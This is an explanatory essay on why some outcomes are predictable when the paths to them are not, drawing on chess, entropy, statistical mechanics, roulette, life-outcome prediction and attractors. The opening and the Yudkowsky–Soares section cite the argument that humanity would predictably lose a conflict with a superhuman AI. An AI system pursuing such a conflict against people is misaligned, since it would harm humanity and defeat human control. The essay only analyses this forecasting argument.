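# When outcomes can be predicted and the paths to them cannot

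## Predicting an end without predicting the way to it

People usually forecast by describing the present and working forward step by step. Some outcomes are easy to predict even though this method fails at the first step. Nobody can follow the molecules of a gas, but the gas will fill its box. A spectator watching a world chess champion play a club player can predict the winner even without knowing the next move. Physicists, biologists, economists and people who study games have all encountered such cases, and they explain them by quite different mechanisms. The idea also matters in a current dispute about AI. Some writers argue that humanity would predictably lose a conflict with a superhuman AI (one better than the best humans at nearly all tasks that require thought, including planning and research), although nobody can describe how the conflict would go.

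### The champion and the drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two men's play apart. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would pick the best move he could find, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction about how the game will end. He thinks the game is more likely to end in a position where Kasparov has won than in a draw or a win for Mr. G, and a Kasparov defeat would be evidence against his belief.

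In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. At each intersection he cannot tell whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on. He can still predict before he gets in that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a coin that turns over once a minute. A simple rule gives the face after a hundred minutes without working through the minutes between, but the same rule also gives the face at any of those minutes. What he knows about his friend lets him predict only the destination, and he can do so without knowing where the drive begins.

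Yudkowsky says the forecast rests on a known goal and on competence in that setting. The friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city. The passenger can believe all this without knowing a single street. If any of these conditions is missing, the forecast is no longer justified. A superb driver with no map in a foreign city may well be late. In the sequel, *Aiming at the Target* (2008), Yudkowsky notes that someone who does not know which colour Kasparov is playing cannot say whether White or Black will win, however sure he is of Kasparov's strength.

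Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the point in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the companion website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They replace Kasparov with Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but they can predict that it will win just by knowing that it is much stronger than its opponent. They then apply the same reasoning to AI systems acting in the world.

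The book calls forecasts of this sort "easy calls". Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that easy calls concern endpoints a system reaches whatever its path, while hard calls concern questions where a small change could drastically alter the answer. Another reviewer, Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, collects the book's examples: your lottery ticket will lose, an ice cube in hot water will melt, and Stockfish will beat you. He complains that the comparison with physics suggests a confidence close to that of natural law. The book allows that easy calls can fail, and gives the example of Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

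### Why outcomes are never more uncertain than paths

A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states or moves by which a process unfolds, such as every move of the game or every turn of the car. An *outcome* is a class of end states, such as "White wins", that many different trajectories can reach. *Coarse-graining* connects the two by grouping detailed states into broader classes and tracking only the classes. In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, the philosopher of physics Butterfield (2012) defines it formally as a partition of the set of all detailed states, meaning a division into cells that do not overlap and that together cover the whole set. Each cell is one coarse state. The rules of chess partition finished games into wins for White, wins for Black and draws.

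We can compare how uncertain a trajectory and an outcome are using *entropy*, the standard measure of uncertainty, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced. Scarlett (2022), in *Information Measures*, treats the information in an event as a matter of how surprised we are that it occurred. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so heads on a fair coin carries one bit and a one-in-eight event carries three. Entropy is the average surprise over everything that might happen. *Entropy and some properties*, a set of university notes, gives the formula as H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where the logarithm is to base 2 if entropy is measured in bits. Entropy in bits is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out what happened. A result that is certain has an entropy of zero.

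Now let X be the trajectory and let f be the rule that reads the outcome off it. Then

H(f(X)) ≤ H(X).

The lecture notes on information theory from MIT OpenCourseWare prove the inequality in two steps. The trajectory X determines the outcome f(X), so the uncertainty about both together equals the uncertainty about the trajectory alone: H(X, f(X)) = H(X). This joint uncertainty is also the sum of the uncertainty about the outcome and the uncertainty about the trajectory that remains once the outcome is known: H(X, f(X)) = H(f(X)) + H(X | f(X)). The last term cannot be negative, so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). The two sides are equal only when every possible trajectory leads to a different outcome, in which case there has been no coarse-graining.

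A biased coin shows how much harder it can be to predict a path than its end. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 101 times. Each toss has about 0.97 bits of uncertainty, almost as much as the one bit of a fair coin, so the whole sequence has about 98 bits. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible sequences, and even the most likely one, all heads, has a chance of only about 4 in 10²³.

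If a coin with a 60% chance of heads is tossed 101 times, the expected number of heads is 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The number of tosses is odd, so there can be no tie, and tails comes up more often only if there are 50 heads or fewer, about two standard deviations below the expected number. A forecaster who predicts a majority of heads will therefore be right about 98% of the time, despite being unable to do better than 60% on any single toss. The remaining uncertainty about the majority is about 0.15 bits.

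### Vague outcomes

The inequality holds for every process, so it shows only that an outcome is no harder to predict than the path to it, not that the outcome can be predicted well. When a fair coin is tossed 101 times, the sequence has 101 bits of entropy and the majority has only one, but a forecast of the majority is still a pure guess.

Describing an outcome loosely enough makes it predictable. With the biased coin, "most tosses land heads" is 98% likely, "at least 30 tosses land heads" is almost certain, and "each of the 101 tosses lands heads or tails" has zero entropy. A forecaster who can choose which outcome to predict can therefore always be right. We still need to explain how an informative outcome can be predictable when the path to it is not.

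Butterfield describes the same problem in processes that run through time. Suppose a deterministic rule takes each detailed state to the next one, and a coarse description groups these states into cells. If two states in the same cell move to different cells, the coarse description is indeterministic even though the detailed one is deterministic. Merging cells until each leads to just one cell is guaranteed to restore determinism. But the merged cells are liable to be so large that they are "uninformative", and Butterfield warns against macro-determinism "won on the cheap" in this way. He offers Brownian motion, the jitter of a grain in a fluid, as an example of macro-determinism that avoids this problem. The grain takes a different path every time, but the probability of finding it in any given place changes according to a definite equation.

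A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that you know nothing if you are 99.9999% sure that the result will fall in a class containing 99.9999% of all states. Yudkowsky concedes in the essay that "Kasparov wins" covers a vast space of positions, but argues that another vast set of positions would prove it false.

He went further in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where he proposed measuring how small a target an agent has hit. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of the total number of possible outcomes divided by the number the agent considers at least as good as the one it achieved. Hitting a one-in-a-million target comes to about 20 bits. The same calculation can measure how specific a forecast is. Exactly half of all sequences of 101 coin tosses have a majority of heads, so forecasting a majority of heads scores one bit. The forecast "You will not win the lottery", for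 a ticket with one chance in ten million, scores about a seven-millionth of a bit. It is nearly certain because it excludes almost nothing, though it can still be useful to somebody about to buy a ticket.

The measure's weakness is that its result depends on how outcomes are counted. The melted ice cube belongs to a class, which physicists call a macrostate, that holds nearly all the possible arrangements of its molecules, but the final temperature of the glass is only one of many possible thermometer readings. Yudkowsky asks for a measure over the outcomes, which somebody has to choose, and he accepts that exact figures are out of reach for most real problems. A rougher test is usually enough, in which the forecast is compared with what someone who knew nothing of the mechanism would expect. A stranger who saw the friend's car pull out, without knowing the purpose of the trip, might give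 the airport one chance in several thousand among all the addresses in the city. The passenger's forecast of about 99% is therefore informative on any reasonable way of counting.

### Coins, pinballs and chess players

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay also objected that an outcome can be predictable when the path to it is not, without any intelligence being involved. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but over many tosses the share of heads will be close to half. One commenter gave the example of pinball, where the ball's path off the bumpers can't be calculated but the ball still ends in the hole at the bottom. Another described a thermostat set to 20°C. He could forecast the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating would switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people come in.

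The objection is right that an unpredictable path to a predictable end does not show that a mind is at work. But the forecasts for the coin and the chess champion rest on different knowledge. A forecaster needs only the chance of heads on each toss to calculate the chance of a heads majority. The same commenters noticed that this does not work for Kasparov, because a forecaster who had a probability for each of his moves would still need to know that he is trying to win.

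*Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. At every turn, a spectator gives a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The spectator expects the same moves from both machines, but he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he supposes that it is better than it looked, whereas he would take the same move from RandomBlue to be a bad one picked by chance.

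A spectator with unlimited computing power could not be in this situation, because he would work through every line of play and see which moves won. The entropy inequality assumes one consistent set of probabilities over whole games, which no human spectator has. He has rough guesses about moves and, separately, a well-founded belief about who will win. That belief must come from something other than the moves, in practice the record of earlier games. Counting positions can't supply it either, because swapping the colours turns every win for White into a win for Black, so neither side has more winning positions than the other.

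The book's three easy calls therefore have less in common than they seem to. The lottery ticket loses and the ice melts because almost all the possibilities lead to those outcomes. Stockfish wins because it is much better than its opponent at a game whose aim and rules everyone knows. Together, the examples suggest five conditions that might make an informative outcome predictable.

- A known skill gap: one side has a better chance than the other of winning a typical decisive event (a point, a goal, a battle or any other episode that counts toward the result), and the forecaster has grounds for knowing it.
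- Many independent routes: several different paths lead to the same outcome, and the failure of one leaves the others as likely to work as before.
- Low variance: luck moves the final result only a little, as in chess, which a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* placed at the far end of a spectrum from roulette, with blackjack between them.
- A clear objective: the forecaster knows which end states a player is trying to reach, or which ones count as a win.
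- Fixed rules: the permitted moves and the test for who has won stay the same from beginning to end.

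## Averaging over many parts: macrostates in statistical mechanics

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the motion of its particles. Physicists use it to explain why a gas fills its box, by counting the ways the molecules could be arranged. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann worked out the essentials in the late nineteenth century.

### Counting the molecules in a box

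A *microstate* is a complete description of a physical system, which for a gas means the position and velocity of every molecule. A *macrostate* is a class of microstates that have the same large-scale properties, such as temperature and pressure. We can simplify the counting of microstates by ignoring the velocities and recording only which half of the container each molecule is in.

Four molecules can be arranged between the left and right halves of a box in 2⁴ = 16 ways. Six of these arrangements put two molecules in each half, and only one puts all four on the left. If every arrangement is equally likely, all four will be on the left one time in 16. With 100 molecules there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ arrangements, and still only one has every molecule on the left. About 96% of the arrangements have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left.

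If each of the N molecules in the box is treated as a fair coin toss, the number on the left has a standard deviation of √N/2. Dividing by N gives the standard deviation of the *share* on the left, which is 1/(2√N). For 100 molecules, that is 5 percentage points. For 10²⁰ molecules, roughly a teaspoonful of air, it is 5 parts in 10¹¹, so a share of 50.0001% would be 20,000 standard deviations from the expected value. Recording which half each molecule is in would take 10²⁰ bits, but the uncertainty about the number on the left is only about 34 bits.

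Boltzmann defined the entropy of a macrostate as S = k ln W, where W is the number of microstates in it and k is a constant. When a gas of N molecules expands from half of a box to fill all of it, each molecule has twice as much room, so W grows by a factor of 2ᴺ.

### Why nearly every microstate gives the same result

Counting microstates is not enough to predict what a gas will do, because the gas follows the laws of motion from its current microstate rather than picking a new one at random. The physicist Bricmont, in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, adds the missing step with an example in which a piston holds a gas in the left half of a box. When the piston is released, nearly all the microstates compatible with "all the gas is on the left" evolve so that the density evens out. In some microstates the molecules all stay on the left, but these are so rare that nobody should expect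 to observe one. A forecaster who knows only the present macrostate can therefore predict the later one, because nearly all the microstates compatible with the present macrostate lead there. This idea is called *typicality*.

An old objection is that the laws of motion work equally well backwards. If we let the gas spread out and then reverse every velocity exactly, the molecules will retrace their paths into the left half. Bricmont accepts that such reversed microstates exist. Their density is as even as that of any other spread-out gas, but they correspond one to one with the microstates that began on the left, so they make up only about one in 2ᴺ of all spread-out microstates.

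Typicality arguments have two limits. An isolated gas will eventually return close to its starting point, although Layzer (2010), in *Cosmology, initial conditions, and the measurement problem*, notes that this typically takes much longer than the age of the universe. Counting microstates also leads to wrong conclusions about the past. Most microstates with an even density had an even density five minutes earlier, but this gas was behind a piston, which we know only because we know how somebody prepared it.

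How a system was prepared can also make forecasts of its future wrong. Layzer cites physicist Erwin Hahn's spin-echo experiment, in which the nuclei in a sample act as tiny magnets. They start in step, then fall out of step until their combined signal vanishes. After Hahn applies a radio pulse, they come back into step and the signal returns as an echo. Anyone who assumed that the sample was a typical disordered one when its signal had vanished would have predicted no echo.

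### When similar starts have different ends

Predicting one macrostate from another requires coarse-graining and the dynamics to *commute*. Let T be the rule that takes each microstate x to the next one, and let f(x) be the macrostate that x belongs to. We need a rule M, which works on macrostates alone, such that

f(T(x)) = M(f(x)).

The left side follows the molecules and then coarse-grains, while the right side coarse-grains and then applies the large-scale rule. The two sides agree only if microstates that start in the same class also end in the same class. Butterfield calls this condition "meshing" and gives the diffusion equation, which describes how ink spreads through water, as an example of M. He allows the condition to fail for a small set of microstates and after a long enough time, and a gas meets it only with both exceptions.

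The condition fails completely for a cone balanced on its tip, an example Layzer takes from the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. The slightest disturbance decides which way the cone falls, so starts that look identical can lead to different outcomes. Layzer thinks the direction is open even in principle, because a large object is seldom in one definite microstate. Bricmont holds that it is always in one, at least in classical physics, and that the probabilities describe our incomplete knowledge of that microstate. On either view, a forecaster cannot predict which way the cone will fall.

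In *Physics in the Real Universe*, the cosmologist Ellis gives the example of a wine glass falling off a table. A description of the glass's shape, position and speed omits the tiny defects that determine where it will crack, so two glasses that match in every visible respect can break into different shards. With a bomb, an outside observer cannot predict even the number of fragments. Coarser forecasts still work, such as that the cone will end up on its side and the glass in pieces on the floor. Whether the dynamics commute therefore depends on which outcome the forecaster chooses to predict.

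Systems near a phase transition, such as water about to freeze, are another exception. When a tiny grain of iron cools through the temperature at which its atomic magnets line up, with no outside magnetic field to favour a direction, it may end up magnetised in either of two opposite directions. We can't predict which from its earlier temperature and magnetisation. Ellis remarks that even the change from water to ice is not fully predictable at present.

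The 1/(2√N) rule breaks down here because it assumes that the parts are independent. If any two parts have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the share becomes

½ √(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ).

If N parts are each equally likely to be in either of two states, and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the share in one state approaches ½√ρ as N grows, instead of shrinking to zero. With a correlation of 0.01, the share among 10²⁰ parts fluctuates by 5 percentage points, as much as among 100 independent parts. Near a phase transition, atoms influence each other over long distances, so fluctuations that would otherwise cancel add up.

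Averaging can be less reliable for societies than for magnets. Holovatch, Kenna and Thurner (2016), in *Complex systems*, describe systems whose parts change their own interactions. For example, the people I talk to affect how I vote, which in turn affects who will talk to me later. Under the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent influences follows a bell curve. The theorem often doesn't apply in such systems, and extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would suggest.

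### Not knowing which variables will matter

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows which large-scale properties to track. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, asks whether anyone can always know this in advance. The question comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who calls a system "unprestatable" if we cannot list its possible states in advance. He distinguishes this from an unpredictable system, whose possible states we can list.

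Palessandro constructs a system with an infinite row of binary digits, of which an observer sees only the first. At each step a separate mechanism may copy a hidden digit into that place, and a hidden digit matters for prediction only if the mechanism will copy it. In one version the mechanism copies the hidden digits in order, so we know that every digit will matter at some point. In the other version it runs all possible computer programs side by side, and copies digit n when program n, run on its own number, finishes. Digit n therefore matters only if program n eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for every program, so no procedure can decide for every digit whether it will matter.

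The proof requires an infinite system. In a finite deterministic one, the states must eventually repeat, so a long enough search would find every variable that will ever matter. Palessandro suggests that the search could still be impractical for large finite systems, but leaves that for later work. The result doesn't affect the forecast that a gas will fill its box, because the relevant variable is already known. It matters more for long-range forecasts in which someone has to guess today what will be worth measuring.

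### The roulette wheel

The *method of arbitrary functions* explains why roulette has stable odds although nobody knows exactly how croupiers spin the wheel. *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013) traces the idea to the philosopher Johannes von Kries, who saw that if the pockets are very narrow, the ball should be as likely to land in one pocket as in the next. Poincaré supplied the proof, which *Poincaré's Odds* (2012) sets out.

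Suppose a wheel has alternating red and black arcs, each of width ε, and no green zero. The colour depends on the total angle through which the wheel turns, and that angle has an unknown probability density φ. If φ lies between m and M over a strip of angles covering one red arc and the black arc next to it, the chances of the two colours there differ by at most (M − m)ε. When φ is smooth, narrower arcs also bring m and M closer together, so the total difference over all the strips shrinks towards zero and the chance of red approaches one half, whatever the shape of φ.

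The arcs don't have to be very narrow. Suppose the total angle follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is the width of one red arc plus one black arc. The chance of red then differs from one half by no more than two billionths, wherever the curve is centred. But if a croupier controls the wheel well enough that the standard deviation is half the width of one arc, the chance of red can be anywhere from about 31% to 69%, depending on where he aims.

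The method requires the spins to vary smoothly on the scale of the arcs, so "arbitrary" is a slight exaggeration. As with a fair coin, it gives the forecaster a probability but doesn't predict the next spin. Philosophers disagree about what the method means for the nature of chance. In *Less is Different* (2011), Butterfield finds it attractive because it reconciles real probabilities with deterministic laws. *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2024) reports that de Canson doubts whether the resulting probabilities are objective enough.

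### Predicting a group and predicting a person

Averaging over many parts does not necessarily make any one of them predictable. Bricmont imagines a billiard ball on a frictionless table with obstacles that quickly magnify small differences in the first shot. A forecaster soon has to consider the ball equally likely to be anywhere on the table, although it is always in one particular place. The forecaster could predict the density of a large number of such balls, but with only one ball there is nothing to average over.

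The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers can predict individual lives, using a study of children born around 2000 in large American cities. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes when the children were about 15, including school grades and whether the family faced eviction. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teams could use 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age nine, and could learn from the later outcomes of 2,121 families.

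The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means they were perfect. The best score for grades was 0.19. Because the score uses squared errors, the typical error was only about 10% smaller than if the team had guessed the average for every child. Scores for the other five outcomes were also low.

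Eviction shows how forecasts for individuals differ from forecasts for groups. About 6% of the families in the training data were evicted, so a forecaster who always predicted "no eviction" would be right about 94% of the time without knowing anything about any particular family. The same rate supports a decent forecast for a group. Among 1,500 similar families, we should expect about 90 evictions, give or take 9, if evictions are independent of one another. They would not be independent in a recession, which would affect many families at once.

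To find out why the individual predictions were so poor, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including children for whom the best algorithm had been badly wrong. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − μ(X))²] + E[(f(X) − μ(X))²].

Here Y is the child's actual grade average, X is the data about the child, f(X) is the prediction, and μ(X) is the mean of Y among all children with the same data. *Irreducible error*, E[(Y − μ(X))²], arises because children with the same data get different grades. *Learning error*, E[(f(X) − μ(X))²], arises because the algorithm's prediction differs from the mean for those children.

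The researchers found several sources of irreducible error through interviews. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15, on a scale from 1 to 4, for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. He had spent that term taking his online classes in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered. Hennessey, another child in the study, had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer available, but the relationship was far worse than those words suggest. Her grade average was 1.25, while the algorithm had predicted 2.71.

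Asking more questions would reduce irreducible error, but it could make the learning error worse. Even if all 12,942 questions had yes-or-no answers, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations, so almost no two children would have the same record. We can't use the interviews to estimate how common each source of error is, because the researchers chose unusual cases on purpose. The Challenge also doesn't set a permanent ceiling on accuracy. The 2025 paper *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* describes successful predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958, though it cautions that the results may not carry over to today's pupils. Predictions for groups don't require such improvements, since we can estimate a group's average well even when its members vary widely.

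### Molecules and opponents

The gas forecast describes what typical microstates do, whereas skilled agents work to reach untypical ones. For example, a lock with a six-digit code opens for only one combination in a million. Someone turning the dials at random will almost certainly fail, but the owner knows the code and opens it every time. A forecast based on typical combinations would therefore be wrong about the owner.

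An agent can still make coarse-graining and dynamics commute. Butterfield represents perfect control as a rule that sends every microstate into one desired macrostate. Similar starts then have similar ends because the controller corrects the differences between them, whereas in a gas the differences mostly cancel on their own. This fits the friend driving to the airport quite well, but not a contest, where two controllers have incompatible targets and at least one must fail. Predicting which one fails requires knowing how good each controller is.

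Opponents also respond to each other. A physicist can ignore the rare microstates that would send a gas back into half its box, because nothing steers the gas toward them, but a chess player's opponent searches for the rare line of play that refutes his plan. A weakness that random moves would expose once in a billion games may decide every game after the opponent finds it. This also makes luck harder to average out. An army that loses a battle because the enemy has broken its codes will probably lose the next one for the same reason, and such correlated losses do not cancel out over many battles.

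I think a contest that happens only once can still be predictable if it contains many decisive events whose luck is mostly independent. A particular gas also expands only once, and the averaging takes place among its molecules during that one run. If the contest depends on a single event, there is nothing to average over, and the forecaster has the same problem as with the single billiard ball.

Having many parts makes it easier to predict which side will come out ahead only if one side has an edge. Predicting which half of a box of air holds slightly more molecules is as much a guess as predicting whether 101 fair coin tosses will give more heads or tails. Most contests present the same problem, because the result depends on who is ahead.

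The commuting condition is the part of the analogy that still holds, and we can apply it without assuming that people behave like molecules. We take all the contests that look the same to the forecaster and ask whether they would end the same way. If a world champion plays a beginner, we can change the opening or what the beginner ate for breakfast and the champion will still win. If two equally good players meet, a poor night's sleep might decide the game, so predicting the winner is like predicting which way the cone will fall.

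## Attractors, feedback and equifinality

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Its resting place is predictable because friction makes different trajectories converge, not because the motions of many particles average out, as they do in a gas.

The physicist Sommerer uses a simplified bowl in *The End of Classical Determinism*. A particle of mass 1 slides along a valley whose height at position x is x². Its acceleration is −γv − 2x, where v is its velocity and γ is the strength of the friction. The −2x term pulls the particle towards the bottom, and the −γv term slows it down.

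This equation has an exact solution, but we can find out where the particle stops without using it. The particle's energy, from motion and height together, is E = ½v² + x², and the equation of motion implies that

dE/dt = −γv².

The right side is never positive, so the energy never rises. It stops falling only when the particle is at rest, and anywhere except the bottom the slope immediately sets the particle moving again. The particle can therefore settle only at x = 0. Mathematicians call a quantity like E, which only falls as the system moves, a *Lyapunov function*. It lets us identify where the system ends up without solving for the path. The argument works for any valley with a single level spot, even if nobody can solve the equation of motion.

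The bottom of the bowl is an *attractor*, a state or set of states toward which a system moves from many starting points. All the starting points that lead to a given attractor make up its *basin of attraction*, which for a single bowl is the whole bowl.

Without friction, the particle's energy would stay constant and it would swing back and forth forever. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, points out that only systems with dissipation like this can have attractors. An isolated gas has no attractors in this strict sense, because its exact microstates never merge.

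### The same end from different beginnings

In *General System Theory* (1968), the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy popularised the word *equifinality* for reaching the same end state from different starting points and by different routes. His main example came from the embryologist Hans Driesch, who found that a normal sea urchin can develop from a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two eggs fused together. Driesch thought no physical process could do this and concluded that a soul-like factor guided the embryo towards its goal.

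Von Bertalanffy replied that Driesch was thinking of *closed systems*, which exchange no matter with their surroundings. Organisms are *open systems*, which constantly take in matter and give it off. In his simplest case, a substance enters a system at a constant rate E, and a fraction k of whatever is present leaves per unit of time. If Q is the amount present and Q₀ the starting amount, then

Q(t) = E/k + (Q₀ − E/k)e^(−kt).

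The last term shrinks toward zero, so the amount approaches E/k whatever it was at the start. Suppose sugar flows into a tank at 10 grams an hour and flows out at a rate of one fifth of the amount present per hour. The amount in the tank will approach 50 grams. After a day, a tank that started empty and one that started with 500 grams will differ by only about 4 grams.

A sealed tank that starts with 500 grams of sugar will still hold 500 grams at the end. Von Bertalanffy generalises this into a proof that a closed system cannot be equifinal in every respect. Some total, such as mass or energy, stays constant, so a system that starts with a different total must end in a different state. Such a system can still be equifinal in other respects. For example, a gas spreads evenly through its box from any starting arrangement, but its final density depends on the number of molecules.

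He also describes rats whose growth stopped on the 50th day because of a vitamin deficiency. After they returned to a normal diet, they reached the normal adult weight along a quite different growth curve. In his model, the final weight depends on how fast the animal builds up and breaks down tissue, not on its starting weight. A forecaster who relies on equifinality therefore has to know these rates and expect them to stay the same. In the tank, for example, doubling the flow of sugar would double the final amount.

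Von Bertalanffy overstated the idea when he held that an open system which reaches a steady state must be equifinal. *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks* (2016) lists ecosystems, ice sheets and the human brain among systems with more than one stable state. Such systems can settle into different states depending on where they start. Equifinality also doesn't separate organisms from machines, as he believed it did. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality* quotes the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff as saying that computer models of goal-directed behaviour have blurred that distinction.

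### A second bowl

Sommerer next puts the particle in a valley with two low points, at x = −1 and x = 1, and a ridge of height 1 between them. Friction still drains its energy, so it will come to rest at one of the low points, except in the rare case where it stops exactly on top of the ridge. Which low point it ends at now depends on where it starts.

For some starting points, the Lyapunov function is enough to predict which well the particle ends in. A particle on the right with energy below 1 can't cross the ridge, and it never will, because its energy never rises. A particle released from rest between x = 0 and about x = 1.41 therefore ends in the right well. One released from higher up the slope may have enough energy to cross the ridge once and end on the left, and one released from higher still may cross twice and end on the right. The basins form alternating bands with smooth boundaries.

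An attractor's *basin stability* is the share of starting points that lead to it. Peter Menck, Jobst Heitzig, Norbert Marwan and Jürgen Kurths proposed the measure in 2013. Researchers usually estimate it by running a simulation from many randomly chosen starting points and counting how many runs end at each attractor. If 800 out of 1,000 runs end in the right-hand well, its basin stability is about 80%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

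Older methods test whether a system returns to its attractor after a tiny push, but the result can be misleading. A ball in a deep but narrow hole returns quickly after a small push, but a moderate one knocks it out for good. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) applies basin stability to a simple model of climate tipping points, where large disturbances are the main concern.

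The result depends on which starting points the researcher samples. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines basin stability relative to a given distribution of disturbances. An 80% share is a good forecast for someone who knows only that distribution, but if they can also see the ball near the bottom of the left well, they should ignore the 80% and predict left.

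### Chaos inside a known attractor

A system is *chaotic* if it follows deterministic rules but small differences in its starting state lead to very different trajectories. Sommerer produces chaos by pushing the particle back and forth in a regular rhythm. At certain settings, the particle moves irregularly inside one of the wells, never coming to rest or repeating its motion. The states it keeps moving among form a *strange attractor*, and there is one in each well.

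In this example, a small error in the particle's position grows on average in proportion to e^(0.135t). A forecaster who knows the position to eight decimal places loses track of the particle after about 50 oscillations. Knowing the position to 20 places extends the forecast only to about 120 oscillations, because each extra digit adds the same short time. But once the particle has settled onto one of the attractors, the forecaster can say which well it will be in after a million oscillations.

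The philosopher Peter Smith thought this mixture of large-scale order and small-scale disorder was what was new about chaos. Werndl agrees that strange attractors have this mixture but denies that all chaotic systems do. For example, a ball on a frictionless billiard table can move chaotically with no attractor to confine it. So a forecaster can't conclude that a system's outcome is predictable just because the system is chaotic. Some non-chaotic systems also combine a predictable attractor with unpredictable motion on it.

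Werndl also argues that errors in chaotic systems do not always grow quickly, contrary to common belief. Errors can shrink for a while even when their average growth rate over infinite time is positive. This happens in parts of the attractor that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found in 1963 in a set of three equations.

Her own account of what is special about chaos uses probabilities. Let B be the event we want to predict and A what we knew about the system n steps earlier. In a chaotic system, as she defines it, the difference

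p(B | A) − p(B)

approaches zero as n grows. Sufficiently old information becomes practically useless, but the forecaster still has p(B), the share of time in which B happens over the long run. One of her examples is a model of an animal population in which next year's population is 4x(1 − x), where x is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum possible. This year's count soon tells us nothing about a distant year. We can still calculate that, from almost any start, the population will be below a quarter of the maximum in one year out of three. As with roulette, the odds are stable but the individual result is not predictable.

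### Fractal boundaries between basins

Chaos can also make it hard to predict which attractor a system will reach. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that systems with several attractors commonly require very accurate knowledge of the start for a reliable forecast of the end. Let ε be the error in measuring the starting point, and let f be the share of starting points whose destination is uncertain because of that error. Then

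f ∝ ε^α,

where α is the *uncertainty exponent*. Researchers can measure it by simulating many pairs of starts a distance ε apart, counting the pairs that end at different attractors, and repeating the exercise with smaller values of ε.

If the boundary between two basins is a smooth line, the uncertain starts lie in a strip along it. Measuring ten times more accurately makes the strip ten times narrower, so α = 1. But a boundary may be *fractal*, with new detail at every magnification. If its α is 0.2, measuring ten times more accurately shrinks the uncertain share by a factor of only about 1.6 (10^0.2). Shrinking it tenfold would require measuring 100,000 times more accurately.

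*Strong-field gravitational lensing by black holes* (2019) gives an example in which the boundary is a Cantor set. To construct this set, we take a line, remove its middle third, remove the middle third of each remaining piece, and continue forever. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ pieces, each 1/3ⁿ of the original length, so together they cover (2/3)ⁿ of the line. Someone who can measure positions to within 1/3ⁿ is unsure of the outcome for roughly this share of starting positions. Tripling the accuracy reduces the uncertain share only to two-thirds of its previous value, which corresponds to α ≈ 0.37.

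In general, α = D − d, where D is the dimension of the space of starting points and d is the dimension of the boundary. If the boundary is a smooth curve in a plane, D = 2 and d = 1, so α = 1. A fractal curve can be so crinkled that it comes close to filling an area, which puts d between 1 and 2 and makes α less than 1.

The rhythmic push in Sommerer's two-well system makes the boundary mildly fractal. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) reports a much smaller exponent for the Hénon map, a standard two-variable example of chaos. Sommerer and the physicist Edward Ott found that the outcome can be even harder to predict when the particle moves in two directions instead of one. The basins in their system are *riddled*, meaning that any region around a starting point, however small, contains points that lead to the other attractor.

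| Boundary | α | Reduction in uncertain share from a tenfold better measurement | Improvement in measurement needed to halve the uncertain share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 10 times | 2 times |
| Two wells with a rhythmic push | 0.85 | 7.1 times | 2.3 times |
| Cantor set | 0.37 | 2.3 times | 6.5 times |
| Hénon map | 0.07 | 1.2 times | about 20,000 times |
| Riddled basins | about 0.01 | 1.02 times | about 10³⁰ times |

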